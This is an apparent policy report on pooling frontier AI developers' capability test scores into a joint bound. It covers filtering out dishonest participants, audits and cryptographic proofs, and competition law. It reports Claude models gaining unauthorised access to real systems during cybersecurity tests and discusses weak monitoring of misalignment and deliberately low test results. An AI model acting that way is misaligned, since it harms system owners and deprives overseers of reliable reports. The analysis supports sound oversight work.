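These results apply most strongly when developers hide their whole scores. A developer that sends one noisy count of its 200 results can already do nearly all the possible damage by lying about the count, and ignoring the noise rule lets it distort the count by only a few more results. Cheu and colleagues recommend either enforcing correct randomisation, for instance with software that can attest to what it ran, or using cryptography to avoid local noise. Masked sums fit the second recommendation, but each developer would have to prove that its hidden number lies between 0 and 200. Without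 that proof, the strongest developer could enter −24 instead of its true count of 12, and the masks would hide the entry while the group's total fell from 36 to 0.

### Filtering out dishonest participants

Some researchers try to find the liars and remove them. In Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, the method works as follows ("Byzantine" is the computing term for participants that may behave arbitrarily):

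1. Each participant sends a histogram, the share of its scores in each bin.
2. The coordinator measures how far each histogram is from its nearest neighbours. With five honest developers out of six, it would use the four nearest.
3. It discards the participants with the largest average distances and computes the quantile from the rest.

The method needs more honest participants than dishonest ones, and the honest ones need large samples.

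Filtering works well in large simulations. In *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*, Lari, Arablouei and Werner simulated 100 participants, 20 of them dishonest, each with 1,000 scores for setting the bound. The target was 90% coverage. Without filtering, coverage fell to 87.5% when the dishonest participants sent only zeros, and was 91.7% when they added random noise to their scores. When they sent scores ten times the honest average, unfiltered coverage rose to 100% and the prediction ranges became nearly four times as wide as with filtering. With filtering, coverage was between 90.0% and 90.1% under all three attacks.

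If a fifth of the scores are fake zeros, the coordinator reaches the 90% mark after counting only 70 of the 80 percentage points that are real, so coverage is 70/80, or 87.5%. If six developers pooled their results and one submitted only fake zeros, coverage would fall to 88%.

In these simulations, the coordinator caught all 20 liars when it knew how many to expect. When it didn't know, a rule that flags unusual histograms still caught them all, but it also wrongly removed about one honest participant. Liars who added only a little noise were harder to find. The smallest group that Lari and colleagues tested had ten participants with 6,371 scores each, and two of the ten were dishonest. The filter removed both liars in all five trials, and coverage stayed just under 90%.

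The guarantees behind these filters are of little or no use with six developers and 200 results each. Kang and colleagues' theorem subtracts an allowance for sampling error from the guaranteed coverage. With 100 bins, one liar and 95% confidence, the allowance is over 600 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With ten bins, it guarantees at most about 12% coverage. Lari and colleagues give a separate condition for perfect filtering. To meet it, six developers would need at least about 3,300 results each, even if the liar's histogram were as different as possible from the others.

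Both methods identify liars by how much they differ from the others, but the AI developer that differs most may simply have the best model. With the four score ranges in the running example (up to 70, 71–80, 81–90 and above 90), the filter discards the strongest developer, although all six are honest. This is a worse problem than the theorem not covering this case, because a filter can work in practice without that guarantee.

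Suppose the strongest developer copies the histogram of the developer that averages 61. The filter keeps the false report and discards the honest one from the second-best developer. The pooled bound falls from 80 to about 78, which covers 87% of the true results, a loss of three percentage points. This fits the argument by Kang and colleagues that a liar close to the honest group can do only limited damage. But the pooled data then contains no true results from the two strongest developers, and the filter requires developers to reveal their whole histograms. For six unequal companies, an order statistic such as the fifth smallest report protects better than this filter.

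### Commitments, spot audits and proofs

A developer can make later changes to its results detectable without showing the results to anyone. Before the exchange, it attaches a long random string to each score, runs the combined text through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprints. If it later alters a result, the fingerprint will no longer match. The random string is necessary because there are only 100 possible scores, and an outsider could otherwise fingerprint all of them and compare.

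Developers should also commit to a plan before testing begins, naming the model, the tasks, the token budget and the number of attempts. Otherwise a developer could run the whole test five times and commit to the lowest set of scores. For a model whose honest report averages the 89th percentile of its results, this would lower the report to about the 86th. A commitment cannot show that the scores were true when the developer committed to them, and a developer could still look for a low score by running trials in secret before filing the plan.

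An outside evaluator can check the records by regrading a random sample of transcripts on the developer's premises. The chance of catching a fraud depends on how many results the developer falsified. To bring the fifth smallest report down from 83 to 79, the strongest developer would have to lower about 20 of its 200 results. An evaluator who checked 20 at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. Lowering the largest report from 88 to 85 would take only about six false results, and a 20-result check would have a 47% chance of finding one. Checking 50 would raise that chance to 83%.

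The audit covers only the transcripts the developer puts in the pool, and even an honest developer may miss some. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, which an auditor sampling at random from the original 141,000 could not have found. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

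**Proving the calculation.** A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. A developer that reports 80 as its 178th smallest result has to prove only that at least 178 of the 200 results in its committed list are 80 or lower and that at least 23 are 80 or higher. The first fact means that the 178th smallest result is at most 80, and the second means that it is at least 80, so it must be exactly 80.

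Developers can use a similar proof to show that they added noise correctly. Each developer commits to a secret random number, the coordinator then announces another, and the two numbers together determine the noise. Neither side can control the noise, and the proof shows that the developer applied it to the results it committed to. This removes the extra power that Cheu and colleagues identified. Developers also can no longer use the excuse that an honest result got unlucky noise.

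Proofs can now also cover the model itself. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. They still require much more computing than ordinary inference, with an overhead of 70 to 95 times according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. At that rate, proving 200 test runs would take as much computing as 14,000 to 19,000 ordinary runs, so a group could reasonably ask for proofs of only a few runs chosen at random.

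Even a complete chain of proofs from the model to the published bound would not show that the developer chose its best model or tried hard to bring out that model's abilities.

### Weak tests and missing models

Weak elicitation is the hardest problem because the transcripts are real, the grades are correct and the quantile follows from the data, even though a better set-up would have produced higher scores. Honest developers also use different set-ups, so a low score is not evidence of bad faith.

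The best available check is for an outside evaluator to try to beat the developer's scores on some of the tasks. The evaluator needs access to the model and enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that evaluators who can only send prompts and read replies may miss abilities that retraining the model or examining its internal workings could reveal. Lasting access to the same version would also let evaluators repeat a developer's tests, which would make it harder for the developer to publish only convenient runs.

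Even a capable evaluator may fail to find a model's limits. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026, hoping to get a quick upper bound on its capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper bound without more hard tasks. If a developer had reported a low score for such a model, METR's test might have shown that the score was too low.

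Detecting an omitted model requires a different kind of check, because nobody can demand proofs about a model they don't know exists. The rules could require each developer to enter the most capable model its staff used in the previous month, and an auditor could check that declaration against internal usage records and employee interviews. The auditor might still miss an exploratory model that only a few people have used.

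### What an assessor learns from withheld material

A reader can trust every number in the exchange and still get the wrong impression. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. The three METR researchers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions.

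Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

They could not have learned that from any joint bound, because Anthropic's 178th smallest test result would be the same whether its monitoring was good or bad. Those examples were short pieces of evidence about particular events, and a quantile discards that kind of detail.

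Withheld material also affected the judgement of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report said the speed-up was large "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. It also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. After seeing the private data, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

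A danger share or a 90% bound could be true but misleading if it fell just on the reassuring side of a threshold, as "not yet by a factor of 2" could. More data would not always resolve the question. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

Supporters of a joint bound can reply that it would complement audits. The October reviewers agreed with Anthropic mainly because its models' abilities were limited, and a joint bound measures abilities. An outside review of one company cannot show whether its rivals' models are equally limited. The exchange could, but only for the tests it covered.

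Auditors could provide the verification that the exchange lacks. METR writes in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that the breadth of analysis and depth of access in the four-company pilot let it bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It also considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of single models at release. An evaluator already inside each company for such an assessment could also check a sample of committed results and retry some tasks with its own tools.

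The developers could then publish the bound more often than auditors visit, along with the date of the last audit and the average gap between the auditors' scores and the developers' own. If the auditors' scores averaged five points higher on the tasks they retried, a reader would know that a bound of 80 was probably too low.

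## Who could run the exchange, and what competition law allows

If the developers mask their counts, the coordinator cannot read any single report, so almost anyone could add up the counts. The harder jobs are persuading enough companies to run the same test and checking that they did. Four bodies might take on both jobs, but none has clear power to make a developer take part.

| Body | Powers today | Likely contributors | What it already receives |
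|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Only what its members agree to | Six | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | None yet | Three founders | Nothing yet |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models by agreement | About five | Models and information that developers volunteer |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests models by agreement | Developers that give it access | Models, including some early versions |

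The Forum is the easiest place to start, because it has six members and their 2025 sharing agreement already covers dangerous capabilities. But competition law makes its members cautious. US companies suspect Chinese rivals of distilling their models, which means training other models on their outputs to copy their abilities. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Meserole testified that the Forum's members had been careful even in discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The Forum's members include no start-ups and not SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, so a bound from the Forum would leave out at least one important rival.

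The Commerce Secretary created CAISI, and Congress has not yet written it into law. A bipartisan bill would do so, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bill would require developers to report accidents to CAISI, and each violation of the law could cost them $1 million. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block a release. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute suggests that a government body could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since it would have only about five leading labs to assess.

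A government institute that ran the tests itself would not need developers to send it their scores. AISI has already run the same simulated network attack on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could publish a joint figure for the models it has tested. However, it can only test the models developers give it, which may not include those they use only internally.

### The planned standards body

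The idea for the new body came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. In September 2026 the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, but by early December there was no public sign that they had.

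*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to add further tests. They have not decided whether the new body should run those tests or how it would divide the work with CAISI. The membership rules are also undecided. The group does not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, though it could include them later if their models become capable enough.

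Supporters of self-regulation can point out that the government has offered few alternatives. The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not get enough support within the Trump administration. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it went further, according to 李. An industry body could also start sooner than a new regulator, with staff who know how the models work. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, compares the effort to safety cooperation between airlines.

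Nearly all US brokers that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Unlike FINRA, the planned AI body would have no government supervisor, and its founders have not said what powers it would have over members. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Some people in the industry fear that the founders' standards would become a barrier for competitors, especially those with open models.

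For a joint bound, the founders' control over the test matters more than their control over the arithmetic. They could choose tasks their own models do badly on, or set the danger level just above their own scores. Three founders are also too few for a useful exchange, and the body would need several more members first. If each founder masked its count of dangerous results, any of them could subtract its own count from the total and learn the combined count for its two rivals. If they instead hid their whole scores at ε = 1 and estimated the share above a threshold, the noise would be 55 percentage points, compared with 39 for six developers.

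### US law on sharing information with rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to fix prices as illegal whatever its effects. If firms exchange information without such an agreement, courts usually apply the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that these exchanges can make markets more competitive, and that courts should consider the structure of the industry and the kind of information shared. An exchange is most suspicious when a few large firms share current, company-specific figures that outsiders cannot see. Six AI developers sharing their latest scores would come close to that description.

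The developers may not be able to defend the exchange by arguing that it improves safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding should be restricted because it would lead to unsafe buildings. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case arguably prevents the authorities from weighing safety benefits against competitive harm. The developers would therefore do better to show that the exchange does not harm competition.

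Until 2023 they could have designed it around a "safety zone" in the health-care antitrust guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 1996. The two agencies said they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or pay among health-care providers if it met these conditions:

- a third party, such as a trade association, managed the survey;
- the data were more than three months old;
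- at least five providers contributed to each published statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it;
- nobody could use the published statistic to identify a particular provider's figures.

The zone formally covered only health care, but lawyers in other industries used it as a guide. Six developers with 200 results each would have met its numerical conditions, because each would supply 16.7% of the data. Three founders of a new standards body would not have met them, because each would supply a third.

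The other conditions are harder to meet. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI once estimated, it grows by about 56% in three months, so results old enough for the safety zone would be out of date. The quantile of quantiles would also fail the last condition, because the published bound is one developer's actual report. A danger share is safer because it adds up all six counts. But one developer supplied 12 of the 36 dangerous results, so a strict official might say it accounted for a third of that statistic.

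The Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in February 2023, calling them too permissive on information sharing, and the FTC followed in July. That September the department sued Agri Stats, which collects data from meat processors, alleging that processors could identify the rivals in its anonymised reports. Six well-known AI developers would be even easier to identify.

In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Their joint guidelines from January 2025 cover information exchange only where it affects workers. The agencies have asked for comments on a replacement for the 2000 guidelines, but they had issued nothing on AI security by August 2026, according to Just Security.

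### EU law

Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and it applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the EU market. Under its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission regards some information exchanges as restrictions "by object", which means it does not have to prove that they had harmful effects. Examples include sharing future prices and sharing future product characteristics that matter to consumers. The Commission judges most other exchanges by their likely effects on the market.

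Limiting the exchange to one round does not avoid the competition-law problem, because the EU's highest court held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that a single meeting between competitors can be enough for a concerted practice. Courts also presume that a company takes account of what it learns from rivals if it stays active in the market.

The EU guidelines have no equivalent of the five-contributor rule. Aggregated data are much less likely to cause a problem if nobody can recognise an individual company's figures, but the Commission warns that even aggregates can help firms collude in a very concentrated market. If an exchange restricts competition, the companies can defend it under Article 101(3) by showing that it brings benefits, that consumers receive a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable and that enough competition remains. Companies can also ask the Commission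 for an informal guidance letter on a new question.

### Whether capability scores are sensitive

A danger score for a released model is not very sensitive, because rivals can pay for access and run many of the same tests themselves, although safeguards may block some answers. A score for an unreleased model is more sensitive, because it can show how good a future product will be. This is especially true of hacking tests, since a model that is good at finding flaws in software is likely to be good at writing software too, and developers sell models for that purpose.

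In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The three companies had also exchanged sensitive information. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The developers would run a similar risk if they used a joint danger share to agree on how strong their safeguards needed to be. A developer with stronger safeguards might then weaken them to the common level.

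Aggregation improves the developers' legal position more than noise does. Neither the old US safety zone nor the EU guidelines set a standard for noise, so an official would probably ask what a rival could learn in practice. Result-level noise would do little to reassure that official, because it barely hides a developer's average. Noise strong enough to hide the whole score makes the joint figure almost useless. A masked sum hides each developer's score and keeps the joint figure useful.

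The antitrust risk may depend most on how the companies use the figure. Felstead (2025) identifies restrictions on output as a separate antitrust concern from information sharing. Six developers that only publish a danger share have exchanged information. If they also agree to delay their releases whenever the share passes 5%, they have agreed to restrict output, which a court could treat much more harshly.

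On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow development (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers base their claim largely on the companies' public statements, and they do not object to any company slowing down on its own. The claim is not about sharing test results, but it shows that private plaintiffs will sue over safety cooperation even when the government does not.

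### Getting permission

Before they start, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security objects that these often take months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found a new vulnerability. The delay matters less for a joint bound, because the developers would settle the whole procedure long before the first exchange. A favourable letter would state how the agency currently intends to act, but would not prevent a private lawsuit or a case under state law.

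The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers another route. Companies that notify the government of a qualifying joint research venture can limit their liability to actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages, if they later lose an antitrust case. Just Security considers this unsuitable for informal contact between researchers, but a written agreement to run a common test has a better chance of qualifying. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

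The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would go further. It would exempt companies that exchange information in good faith to evaluate or reduce listed AI risks, which include substantial help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and AI that people can no longer properly oversee. An exchange of scores on those risks would fit the exemption well, and it would not require advance notice to the Justice Department, although an agreement to delay releases would.

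The protection has limits:

- Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only for a security purpose, so the exemption could win a lawsuit but might not stop one from starting.
- A company that received information would have to use it for a security purpose and keep controls against other uses. A developer that consulted the joint bound when planning its product releases might therefore lose its protection.
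- Companies could not exchange price or cost information, divide up markets or boycott a rival.

Google supports the bill, according to a summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026). A Just Security article also supports it, though its authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors. OpenAI has said it does not need a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

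FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts that companies are sincere when they ask for safety rules and an antitrust exemption together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the experts the Chamber consulted also opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

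Much of this criticism concerns a coordinated slowdown, which a joint bound does not need. The developers also should not wait for the bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that its sponsors had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, but in September Claims Journal called the chances of any AI proposal passing that year slim. Even if the bill became law, it might not last. It is modelled on a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyber threats, and *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap keeps that law in force only until 11 December 2026.

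### What developers already have to disclose

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger public safety.

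SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are not public. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about serious safety incidents, but the law does not require it to combine test scores.

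New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, the act is similar to California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 usually gives them 15 days.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including evaluation results, by the time they put the model on the market. They publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. Meta declined to sign. These duties may largely not apply to a model that a company never sells or uses to provide a service in the EU.

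A joint bound would still be useful under these rules because each company chooses its own tests, so a regulator with six reports could not combine their scores. The largest gap is for internal models, since the public gets no regular figure for how dangerous they are. California could fill part of that gap without any agreement between rivals by asking every large developer to include one common test in its internal-use summary and publishing only the combined result. That would probably require changing the law.

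### The minimum terms of an agreement

Until a government does something similar, the developers would need a written agreement. The Forum could host it, and an outside evaluator or a government institute could hold the tasks. The agreement would need at least five terms.

1. **A common test.** Each developer draws 200 tasks at random from one large pool and runs them with the same software and token budgets. It enters the most capable model its staff used in the previous month, released or not. The outside body keeps the names of unreleased models confidential.

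2. **A fixed question.** The group asks what share of results were above 90, and chooses that threshold before anyone runs the test. Each developer sends one masked count, and the coordinator publishes the share as a whole percentage. The members do not discuss future products or agree on how they will respond to the figure.

3. **A schedule.** The exchange takes place every three months on dates fixed a year ahead, whether or not a member has a new model. If members could choose the date, rivals might guess that one of them had made an advance. All members learn the result when the public does, so none gets an early look at the state of the industry.

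4. **Membership rules.** Any developer that meets published technical criteria can join, because keeping a competitor out could itself break competition law. At least five developers must contribute to each figure, and each supplies the same number of results. If one of the six misses a round, the other five can continue, but if two miss it, the coordinator publishes nothing. New members join in pairs, to protect their counts from outsiders.

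5. **An audit right.** An evaluator that the developers do not control can regrade a random sample of transcripts, retry some tasks and check that each company entered the right model. It reports to the public whether the figure is sound, without naming scores. If a developer refuses an audit or fails one, the coordinator withdraws the affected figure and the group can expel that developer. It has to announce the expulsion, or members could break the rules at little cost.
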